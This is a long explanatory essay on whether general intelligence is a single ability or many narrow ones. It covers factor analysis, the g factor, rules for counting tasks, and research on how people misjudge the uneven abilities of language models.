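# Is general intelligence one ability, or very many narrow ones that people cannot tell apart?

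## What does the claim say?

General intelligence is the usual name for whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine do well at many different kinds of problem. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by looking at how people differ in it. Many AI researchers treat it as the goal of their field and call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some people in both fields doubt that the term refers to a single thing. The strongest version of this view is that "general intelligence" is a convenient label for a huge number of narrow abilities that only look alike to humans.

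A student may solve algebra problems, write clear essays and plan a two-week rail trip with sensible connections. A language model, an AI system that learned from large amounts of text, may do the same. Each may be using a single ability, which could fairly be called "reasoning", or three separate abilities that happen to occur together. Success at all three tasks does not show which, because we would expect it in either case.

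The claim has three parts: general intelligence is made up of separate abilities, there are very many of them, and people cannot tell them apart. If the mind had exactly eight abilities, the first part would be true but the second would be false. If algebra and essay writing were separate abilities and teachers already knew this, the third part would be false.

Well-known sceptics usually defend only part of this claim. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict: young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. This supports dividing intelligence into separate abilities, but Gopnik doesn't say how many there are, and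 she can tell these two apart. The AI researcher Yann LeCun comes closer to the claim that people cannot tell the abilities apart. In a podcast interview covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called human generality "simply an illusion". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, attributes the illusion to blind spots: people do not notice the tasks they cannot do. But people could overlook every task that humans cannot do and still accurately distinguish the abilities that humans have.

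### Three versions of "only a label"

A task here is a kind of problem with inputs, acceptable outputs and a way of scoring those outputs. On the summary version of the claim, "general intelligence" only summarises performance over many tasks, much as "fitness" might summarise a runner's times and a weightlifter's lifts. Capital as Power's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2021) argues for this by replacing "intelligence" with "performance". If a friend announced a top score on a "general performance test", you would naturally ask what they had performed.

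Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a related but more careful view. They accept that general intelligence exists, meaning the ability to achieve many sorts of goals in many sorts of environments, but deny that it is a unified capacity. They argue that any single score for it depends on arbitrary choices about which tasks to count and how much weight to give each. For example, if Ana scores 90 in algebra, 60 in essays and 60 in planning, and Ben scores 60, 80 and 75, Ben leads 72 to 70 when the three are weighted equally. Ana leads 75 to 69 when algebra gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each.

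In the separate-mechanism version, different internal parts do different tasks, and the tasks share no important part. In the separate-learning version, a person or machine has to put separate effort into learning each task, with little help from the others.

One version of the claim can be true of a machine while another is false. Suppose an old desktop computer has one processor and three programs: an algebra solver, a grammar checker and a route planner. The same processor runs all three, so the separate-mechanism version is false at the level of hardware. Someone who counts programs as parts will disagree, so the verdict depends a good deal on the level at which one looks for parts. The separate-learning version is true, because programmers had to write each program from scratch. The summary version is also true, because the average of the three programs' scores reflects three unrelated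 pieces of programming.

Now suppose a company trains one neural network on a large amount of text, makes three copies, and trains each copy further on one of the three jobs. The copies share no working parts, so the separate-mechanism version holds. The separate-learning version fails, because the first round of training helped with all three jobs. The average score is also more than a summary here, because a better first round would have raised all three scores.

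The versions need different evidence. The summary version needs tables of scores, which show, above all, whether performance on some tasks predicts performance on others. Good prediction makes the summary useful, but refuting the claim that general intelligence is only a summary requires evidence of a shared cause. The separate-mechanism version depends on direct studies of brains and networks, and on dissociations, which are cases in which one ability is present or lost while another is not. An example is a stroke patient who loses speech but can still do arithmetic. The test of the separate-learning version is transfer, meaning improvement on one task caused by training on another.

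### Correlations, factors and components

Much of the argument about general intelligence runs on tables of scores, and a few statistical ideas are enough to follow it.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together across a group of test-takers. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the score on one test fixes the score on the other. At 0, a straight-line prediction from one to the other is no better than guessing the average. Below 0, people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other, as one would expect from a trade-off between two abilities. The square of r is the share of one test's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36%. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call this a positive manifold.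 The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in school marks in 1904.

A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher infers from correlations. With scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the simplest model is:

score on test i = wᵢ × F + eᵢ

F is a person's standing on the factor, and eᵢ is everything specific to test i, including luck. The loading wᵢ measures how strongly the test's scores correlate with the factor. If the tests share only this factor, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.45.

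A general factor, or g, is the one factor on which every test in a set loads positively. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) explains why it has to appear when all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. A theorem of linear algebra guarantees that the dimension with the largest share of the variance will then relate positively to every test. Finding a general factor therefore adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are all positive.

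The first principal component is similar to the general factor but needs no unobserved variable. It is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and each later component does the same relative to all those before it. The manual of the statistics program Stata describes principal component analysis as a technique for data reduction. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. With rescaled scores, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

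### A worked example

Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at the same positive r. Since no test stands out, the first component weights them all equally, at 1/√k each. Its variance combines k variances of 1 with k(k−1) correlations of r, all divided by k, which comes to 1 + (k−1)r. The total variance is k, so the first component's share is:

(1 + (k−1)r) / k

Four tests at r = 0.6 give 2.8/4, or 70%. The other three components get 10% each.

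Even if the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 25% of the variance, because each of the four components would account for an equal share. Ten tests with the same correlation, r = 0.6, would give 64% instead of 70%, so percentages from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. A single factor fitted to the four tests accounts for only 60% of the variance, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

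More importantly, the 70% describes the scores and doesn't identify their causes. A single ability behind all four tests, with a loading of about 0.77 on each, would produce it. So would sixteen independent abilities of equal weight, if twelve of them served three tests each, with three abilities for every possible trio of tests, and the other four served one test each, one for each test. Each test would then draw on ten abilities and share six of them with any other test, so every correlation would be 0.6. These correlations are identical to those from a single ability, even though none of the sixteen abilities is used in all four tests.

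*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a long essay against causal readings of g, credits Godfrey Thomson with showing in 1914 that many independent abilities can produce the appearance of one general factor, and repeats his demonstration by computer with 2,766 abilities. The essay also reports that in a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causal model behind any of them, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. Philosophers call this kind of problem underdetermination. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) treats factor analysis as a precise case of it, because the evidence does not fix which unobserved causes lie behind the scores. These results show that the correlations alone cannot establish a single cause, though one may still exist.

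The sceptics' complaint that a composite score is arbitrary also loses much of its practical force when tests correlate highly. Suppose two examiners disagree about what to test and choose ten tests each, with none in common, from a pool in which every pair correlates at 0.6. Their total scores will correlate at 0.94. If the tests in the pool were uncorrelated, the totals would be too. The result may not hold for other test-takers or other pools of tests, a qualification Chilson and Schwitzgebel would stress. They argue that IQ-style puzzles may go along with wider capacities in humans, but that this does not justify assuming the same of a machine.

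### How many factors?

An essay in Cato Unbound (2007) argues, against defenders of g, that a positive manifold does not mean one factor is enough, because a set of all-positive correlations can need any number of dimensions. For example, suppose two algebra tests and two essay tests correlate at 0.8 within a subject and at 0.3 across subjects. Every correlation is positive, and the first component accounts for 60% of the variance, but a second one, which contrasts algebra with essays, accounts for another 30%. A researcher could describe this table as a general factor plus a contrast, or as an algebra factor and an essay factor that correlate with each other. Both descriptions fit equally well, so any reason to prefer one has to come from outside the table.

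Researchers also have to decide which of the smaller components are real and which are accidents of the sample. An old rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, which is the average eigenvalue when scores are standardized. This rule keeps too many components, because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1 in any finite sample. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, instead keeps only components with larger eigenvalues than those found in random data with the same number of people and tests.

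*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes the common form of the procedure. An analyst puts the scores in a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, then shuffles each column separately. This keeps each test's set of scores but leaves only chance correlations between tests. The analyst computes the components of many such shuffled tables to see how large a first component chance can produce. If the real first component is larger than a chosen percentile of the shuffled ones, the analyst keeps it and compares the second with the shuffled second ones, continuing until a component fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) notes that Horn himself compared against the average of the random values. Later users often take the 95th percentile, which is stricter.

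The choice of rule can change the answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies both rules to AI scores on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems that researchers use to score and compare models. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep the second factor under the old rule, but the 95th percentile of the shuffled data was 1.92, so parallel analysis rejected it. With few test-takers, the threshold is high, and parallel analysis can easily reject a real but modest factor.

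*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) points out another weakness of parallel analysis that matters particularly for this question. Existing versions are sensitive to large signals, so one strong factor can hide weaker ones. Part of the reason is that the eigenvalues have a fixed total. If four eigenvalues add up to 4 and the first is 2.8, the other three share only 1.2, whereas in the shuffled data the 4 is divided more evenly. A finding of one factor is therefore least secure where the first factor is very strong.

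### Two meanings of "general"

The last few pages concern shared variance, that is, whether test-takers who do better on one test also do better on the others. "General" can also mean broad range, the variety of tasks that a single person or system can handle. People easily confuse the two senses, but neither implies the other.

Nearly all adults can recognise a friend's face, follow a conversation and cross a crowded room. These abilities are wide-ranging, but if everyone gets full marks on all three, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate. The opposite case would be fifty chess programs that differ only in the speed of their computers and are tested on openings, endgames, puzzles and fast games. The faster ones would do better on every test, so the scores would correlate highly and produce a strong general factor. That factor would have a single cause, computer speed, yet none of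 the programs could write a sentence.

The dispute over whether humans are general is mostly about the range of tasks they can handle. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a defence of the concept on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that human intelligence is not universal but says that people can learn and solve a far wider variety of new problems than the chess computer Deep Blue could. Correlations among human test scores have little bearing on that comparison because they describe differences between people. Range can mean the tasks a system performs now or the tasks it could learn. Goldfeder and colleagues draw this distinction and reject human generality in both senses. In either sense, comparing ranges means counting tasks, which requires a rule for when two tasks are different.

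## When are two tasks different tasks?

Without a rule for counting tasks, it is trivially true that there are very many of them. Someone who can add 347 and 285 on paper can usually also do it aloud, on an abacus or in Roman numerals, and a sceptic can count these as four tasks. *Semantic Deception* (2025) asked language models to do the same five additions repeatedly, each time in a new set of invented symbols with a dictionary for decoding them. One could call this five tasks, two (decoding and adding), or as many as there are dictionaries. A defender of general intelligence can instead describe a whole school exam as "answering questions" and count one task. None of these counts depends on anything inside the people or machines that take the test. The claim that there are very many tasks becomes empirical only once someone fixes a rule for counting them and then finds out what number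 it gives.

### Adding three-digit numbers

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 problems that add one to another. A machine could answer them all with a lookup table of 810,000 entries. Deleting the entry for 347 + 285 would not affect the entry for 347 + 286, and the machine could not use the remaining entry to recover the deleted one. For a machine that uses this table, three-digit addition is 810,000 tasks.

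The school method needs far less, only a ten-by-ten table of a hundred digit sums and one rule about carrying that works in every column. To add 347 and 285, a child recalls that 7 + 5 is 12, writes 2 and carries 1. In the next column, 4 + 8 is 12 and the carried 1 makes 13, so the child writes 3 and carries 1 again. The last column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 632.

The table and the child both get full marks, but we can tell them apart with new questions. Suppose a teacher hides a random half of the 810,000 answers before anyone builds the table or teaches the child. The table then has no answers for the hidden half. The child still gets those sums right, because the visible half contains every pair of digits many times. (As few as 34 well-chosen sums would contain every pair.) AI researchers call the questions in the hidden half held-out questions.

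Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, ran tests of this kind on a small language model trained from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits, which allows about a million possible questions. When the model wrote its answers with the units first, it went from failing at addition to doing it perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. It could therefore answer more than 99% of the possible sums without having seen them, which no lookup table could do. When it wrote the leading digit first, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. This order is harder because the leading digit can depend on every column at once.

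There are methods between the table and the school method, though. The million sums can be arranged in a grid, with the first number picking the row and the second picking the column. Every entry is a row amount plus a column amount, so someone who noticed this could fill in gaps by comparing rows, without knowing that numbers have digits. This method also passes a test on randomly chosen held-out sums, but it fails when a number never appears in training, because its whole row is then blank. Lee and colleagues left out 500 numbers, and the model that wrote units first still added them correctly. When they kept the digit 5 out of the units place, its accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. When they left out a whole length of number, the model struggled with that length. It had learned something much better than a list of answers, but what it learned was tied to the lengths it had practised.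 For this model, "one task for each length" describes addition better than either 810,000 tasks or a single task.

A shared procedure may also differ from the one people use. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learning addition mastered the leading digit first and the units last, whereas children start with the units and carry upwards. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still reports signs of structured computation, rather than mainly memorised patterns, in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

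*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that no finite set of held-out questions can settle which rule a system has learned. The argument uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Testing her on larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not versions that differ from addition only at even larger numbers. In the researchers' experiments, models were nearly perfect on additions of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers also examined six published remedies, many of which helped with longer sums, but the collapse remained.

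The logic is sound, but it applies to people as much as to models, and we still accept that bookkeepers can add. A tester can still rule out the rival explanations that there is some reason to suspect. An obvious one is that the ability is limited to sums of a certain length, because any training set has a longest sum.

According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own explanation is that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because a community corrects people who say otherwise. On that view, people decide which questions belong to addition. But no convention can determine whether a particular brain or network handles all those questions in one way.

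### A machine that only looks things up

A held-out test would be impossible for the machine Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), because there would be no questions left to hold out. Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle write out every one in which one side's remarks all make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until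 the hour is up.

The machine would talk sensibly about anything the judge brought up, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking. If he is right, even a record of what a system would say in every possible hour-long conversation doesn't show how the system works. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is largely about what intelligence is. The three-digit table is enough to show the narrower point that two systems can give the same answers by entirely different means.

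The machine is also the most extreme case of the claim that general intelligence is only a label, because each of its replies is a separate task, but the judge thinks they come from a single fluent mind.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block works from a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At about a hundred sentences an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This fairly defends a point about definitions, but it gives no reason to think that any real person or machine works this way.

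*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a spoken test a memorizing machine could pass if its memory filled the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. The answer is about 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time signals take to cross the memory. A universe ten times older would add less than a second. Shieber estimates that English speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the length of the list the machine must store by roughly 100,000.

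In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque makes the same argument with addition. A table of the answers to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but a booklet with a ten-by-ten digit table and four short procedures is enough to work out any of them. He concludes that anyone who reliably gets these sums right without outside help must be taking the numbers apart and combining the results, and that this is what adding is.

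Levesque grants that tables for small sums can exist, and the three-digit table would fit easily on a phone. He also points out that the size of the digit table is a choice. In binary, a two-by-two table is enough, but addition takes many more steps. Adding decimal digits in pairs requires a hundred-by-hundred table and about half as many steps as adding them one at a time. Adding three digits at a time handles three-digit numbers in one step, which is the same as using the lookup table. The "hundred facts" in the school method therefore come from our habit of writing numbers in base ten.

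The size argument rules out the extreme version of the claim. No system that answers an open-ended range of questions can store a separate answer to each, so some of its machinery must serve many questions. But that doesn't mean any one part serves them all. Block suggests a hybrid that needs less storage, combining a fairly small stock of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which answered any remark containing "father" with a stock question about fathers. A machine with ten thousand procedures, each able to answer a million questions, would avoid the storage limit and still clearly have very many narrow abilities.

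### Three rules for counting

One way to count tasks is by dissociation, which treats two tasks as distinct if a person or machine can lose the ability to do one, or never have it, while still being able to do the other. If a stroke leaves a bookkeeper able to multiply but not to subtract, her brain can't be using exactly the same parts for both. A single case is weak evidence, since general damage may knock out the harder task first. A second patient who can subtract but not multiply makes the evidence much stronger. This rule suits the separate-mechanism version of the claim.

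The separate-learning version needs a criterion based on transfer instead, where two tasks are distinct if training on one does not improve performance on the other. The held-out sums were a small test of transfer, with the training sums as one group of tasks and the held-out sums as another.

The separate-learning version can also use the amount of learning required, which measures how much two tasks overlap. Suppose someone would need 600 hours to learn French alone and 600 to learn Spanish alone. If learning both takes 1,200 hours, they are separate tasks. If it takes 800, the overlap saves 400 hours, a third of the 1,200. For a machine, the measure could be training examples or computing time.

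Transfer and cost can give different answers about the same pair of tasks. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had already trained on large amounts of text, did poorly at arithmetic before any further training. Judged by immediate improvement, learning language had done little for arithmetic. Yet the models then became reasonably good at some basic arithmetic from a small number of examples, so the earlier training had apparently paid part of the bill. (Some of it may have been arithmetic, since text from the internet contains sums.)

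Dissociation and transfer can conflict more sharply. A stroke can leave a person able to write a sentence but unable to read it back, which makes reading and writing two tasks by dissociation. But by transfer they are hardly separate, because a child who can read a word already knows much of what it takes to write it. Conversely, someone who memorises the capitals of Africa and then the kings of England presumably uses the same memory for both, so an injury to it would damage both, but knowing the first list doesn't help with learning the second. For these lists, the claim that abilities are narrow is true if it means that they are learned separately, but false if it means that they use separate mechanisms.

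The summary version doesn't depend on any of the three rules, because anyone can average the scores on any list of tasks, but choosing the list is difficult.

### Is every general score arbitrary?

In his essay about a "general performance test", the social scientist Blair Fix objects to all measures of general intelligence because they depend on the choice of tasks. A critic can always add another task to a psychologist's list. IQ tests, for example, leave out athletic, social and artistic skill, and the choice of tasks affects who scores highest. Fix compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 examined about 10,000 times as many positions per second as the one that beat Dreyfus in 1967. Kasparov would be far ahead of Dreyfus on a test of chess alone, but his lead would shrink with every added task in which he is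 ordinary.

An endless list of tasks is not a problem in itself. The possible sums are endless too, but correctly answering a few hundred well-chosen ones is good evidence that someone can add, because carrying works the same way in the rest. The objection is sound if performance on the included tasks fails to predict performance on the omitted ones, which researchers can test.

Fix tries to show by simulation that a general score is ambiguous even when tasks correlate strongly. He gives 10,000 imaginary people a chain of 10,000 tasks, each correlating at 0.99 with the one before it, as multiplication might with division. As he averages over more tasks, the differences between people shrink sharply. He calls this unavoidable, but it depends on how he arranged the tasks. The correlations multiply along the chain, so tasks 100 apart correlate at about 0.37 and tasks 460 apart at about 0.01.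 About nine in ten pairs are further apart than that and practically unrelated, which is why the differences cancel out. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.6 instead, the spread of people's averages would never fall below 77% of the spread on a single task, however many tasks he added.

Defenders of g reply that it hardly matters if the choice of tests is arbitrary, because different batteries (sets of tests) give nearly the same general factor.

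The strength of the reply depends on how different the batteries are. In Fix's chain, total scores on tasks 1–10 and tasks 11–20 would correlate at 0.94, the same as the totals of the two examiners who drew their tests from a single pool. If the second battery were 460 places along the chain from the first, the correlation would fall to 0.01, whereas in the pool it would stay at 0.94 for any choice of tests. Agreement between neighbouring batteries therefore can't distinguish a chain from a pool. IQ tests may well be neighbours if, as Fix complains, taking them always means sitting at a desk and responding to words. He adds that no one has ever attempted a test covering the full range of human behaviour.

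The chain also makes abilities hard to count. Closeness comes in degrees, so a count needs a cut-off, and two researchers who agree on every score in the table could still differ by hundreds in the number of abilities they count. If a correlation of 0.99 is enough to merge two neighbours, and merging continues along the chain, all 10,000 tasks become one. If every pair within a group has to correlate above 0.5, there are at least 145 groups, and with a cut-off of 0.9 there are at least 910.

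## Can people tell which abilities go together?

Researchers can use tables of scores to argue about where one ability ends and another begins, but most people judge which abilities go together from the people they have met. An employer who reads a well-written application assumes that the applicant can also follow instructions, and someone who reads a well-written answer from a chatbot may assume the same of the chatbot. If people cannot tell narrow abilities apart, such judgements are unreliable.

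### Abilities that nobody notices

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, argue that intuition is a bad guide to the mind because much of the mind's work is effortless. We see a room already divided into objects, people and smiles, so we treat the divisions as facts about the room and overlook the computation that produced them. They call this "instinct blindness" and quote William James, who wrote in 1890 that a broody hen would probably find it monstrous that any creature could be indifferent to a nestful of eggs. Effortless abilities don't feel like abilities, so people are likely to leave them out when they list what a mind can do.

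Cosmides and Tooby also report experiments in which people do much better on one of two problems with the same logic. One problem is to test an astrologer's claim that every Leo is brave. This requires checking the Leos, in case one is a coward, and the cowards, in case one is a Leo, but fewer than 10% of people realise this unprompted. The other is to test whether people follow the rule that anyone who eats the cookies must first have made their bed. This requires checking the cookie-eaters and the people with unmade beds, and 70% to 90% of people get problems of this kind right. A logic teacher might well count both as one task, checking an if-then rule, and expect the same students to pass both. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the gap to a specialised mechanism for catching cheats, but the scores alone don't show that one exists.

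AI researchers noticed something similar when they tried to build these abilities. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that we are least aware of what our minds do best. Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning, which would also explain why seeing feels easier to us than reasoning.

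So people misjudge how hard some abilities are and overlook others altogether. But neither mistake is quite the same as being unable to tell abilities apart. Someone can badly underrate the difficulty of walking and still know that walking and algebra are different abilities.

### Abilities that never come apart

Experience can also mislead for a statistical reason, even if someone knows exactly what everyone around her can do. Suppose every adult she meets can do both A and B or neither. A and B may be the same ability, or they may be two abilities that an ordinary childhood always supplies together. Under either hypothesis, she is certain to find A and B together or not at all. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Here that ratio is always 1, so even ten thousand people would not change her opinion about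 which hypothesis is right.

Exceptions help people tell two abilities apart only if they are common enough to meet. If one person in a thousand has ability A without ability B, someone who knows two hundred people well has about an 18% chance of knowing an exception. A neurologist who treats stroke patients will see many more exceptions.

A machine that can do A and not B is better evidence that the two are separate abilities, because it did not acquire its abilities the way people do. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that accurately summarises real books can summarise nonexistent ones just as confidently. A person who can summarise a novel well usually also knows when they have never heard of one, so we had little reason to think of these as two abilities until machines had one without the other.

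The example refutes the idea that anything able to summarise books must also know which books exist, but it doesn't show that the human brain uses different parts for the two tasks. Similarly, a pocket calculator multiplies without understanding language, but we can't infer from this whether people use language when they multiply.

Experience with other people makes it sensible to expect the two abilities to go together in a person, but that expectation can mislead people about a machine. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about AGI, cites the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues for the view that people reason about unknown agents from what they know about humans, because that knowledge is readily available. The paper adds that AI experts are under the same pressures as everyone else.

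*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measures this habit in a laboratory experiment. People made decisions and predicted what an AI model would choose in the same situations. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual choices. The experiment supports the general explanation, but it concerns choices and doesn't test whether people misjudge abilities.

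### Judging a partner at trivia

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested people's beliefs about abilities. In January 2023 they had 203 online workers answer sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an earlier participant or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores. The researchers matched the AI and human partners by accuracy on each topic. For instance, the weak AI partner got 29% of the art questions and 63% of the mathematics questions right, against 30% and 60% for the weak human partners.

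The researchers then compared two statistical models of the workers' estimates. In one, a worker attributes a single ability to the partner; in the other, a separate ability for each topic. The researchers held back each worker's last four estimates and tested how well each model predicted them. For AI partners, the separate-abilities model typically gave about 18% probability to the score the worker named, and the single-ability model gave about 16%. Guessing at random among the thirteen possible scores would give 8%. The gain is modest, but the separate-abilities model also did better on two other measures of fit and on the estimates for human partners.

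The workers therefore told the topics apart. But they expected an AI partner's abilities to be much more correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round, workers with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. Four rounds of feedback did not fully correct this, and their estimates for the different topics stayed too close to the partner's overall average.

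Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, but their design may have exaggerated it. To match the human scores, they gave the strong AI partner a different language model or set-up for each topic, so workers who thought they were judging one system were judging several. A single system's scores might have correlated more strongly across topics, which would have made the workers' expectations less wrong.

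### From one answer to the next

The trivia workers saw whole sets of answers, but Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

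In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually did not revise their estimates. This is evidence against the idea that they see one undivided intelligence in a chatbot, because then every answer should have shifted their expectations about every other question at least slightly. Some may have felt a shift too small to report, however. To get enough revisions to study, the researchers had to choose pairs that were likely to change people's minds.

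A small language model trained on the earlier judgements could predict which new pairs of questions would lead people to revise their beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right achieved 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. People therefore largely agreed about which questions go together, and the benchmarks' subject headings captured only part of that agreement.

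Their shared expectations could still be wrong about a particular model. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got a line of arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of three footballers as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the model's first answer became more confident that it would get the second question right.

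Vafa and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring eight language models on sampled pairs of questions. The formula for one pair is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability a person would give that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The scores are totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a user would rely on the model whenever b was at least 50%, and with α = 99 only when b was at least 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and the smaller model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392.

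The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. But the difference is small. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the scores imply that people would be roughly 62% confident in answers GPT-4 gets wrong and 61% in those Alpaca gets wrong. With only 500 sampled pairs, the difference could be noise. The beliefs in the calculation also came from the small language model's imitation of people. The individual failures are better evidence of misplaced expectations than the ranking is.

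### Do models fail where people expect?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families with human ideas of difficulty. It used five kinds of question, including sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams and geography. Each question's difficulty rating, calibrated with a survey, was the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" was rated 18, and a sixteen-letter anagram was rated 97.

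Accuracy fell as rated difficulty rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. Someone who guessed that a model would do worse on the longer of two anagrams would usually have been right.

However, the models also failed on questions that people find very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, though it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. The researchers describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail to add 3913 and 92. A person who can do the first can almost certainly do the second, which is why a teacher who has seen a pupil do long sums doesn't bother to set short ones.

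People were not good at catching the errors afterwards either. In a second survey, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They accepted too many wrong answers for the models to be used safely, except on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

These results are about difficulty within each kind of question, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people know which kinds go together. They also come from models released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same mismatch in several later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes can't be used to estimate an error rate.

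People expect anyone who can do hard problems to be able to do easy ones, and this also affects how they react to mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors on hard ones. Similarly, a small language model used by Vafa and colleagues predicted that people would be unlikely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question after seeing a correct answer to a basic question about colour, but more likely to do so after seeing a wrong one. This reasoning is sound for a chemistry student, but much less so for a machine that can do the chemistry and still get the colour wrong.

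### Jagged intelligence

AI researchers call a profile of this kind jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users of a jagged system cannot see in advance where its strengths and weaknesses lie. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven, but it isn't jagged in this sense because nobody is surprised that it can't write a letter. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that appeared similar.

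Whether a system counts as jagged therefore depends partly on the observer. If users learned exactly where a model fails, its abilities would be just as uneven but would no longer surprise them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" similarly depends on what people are used to.

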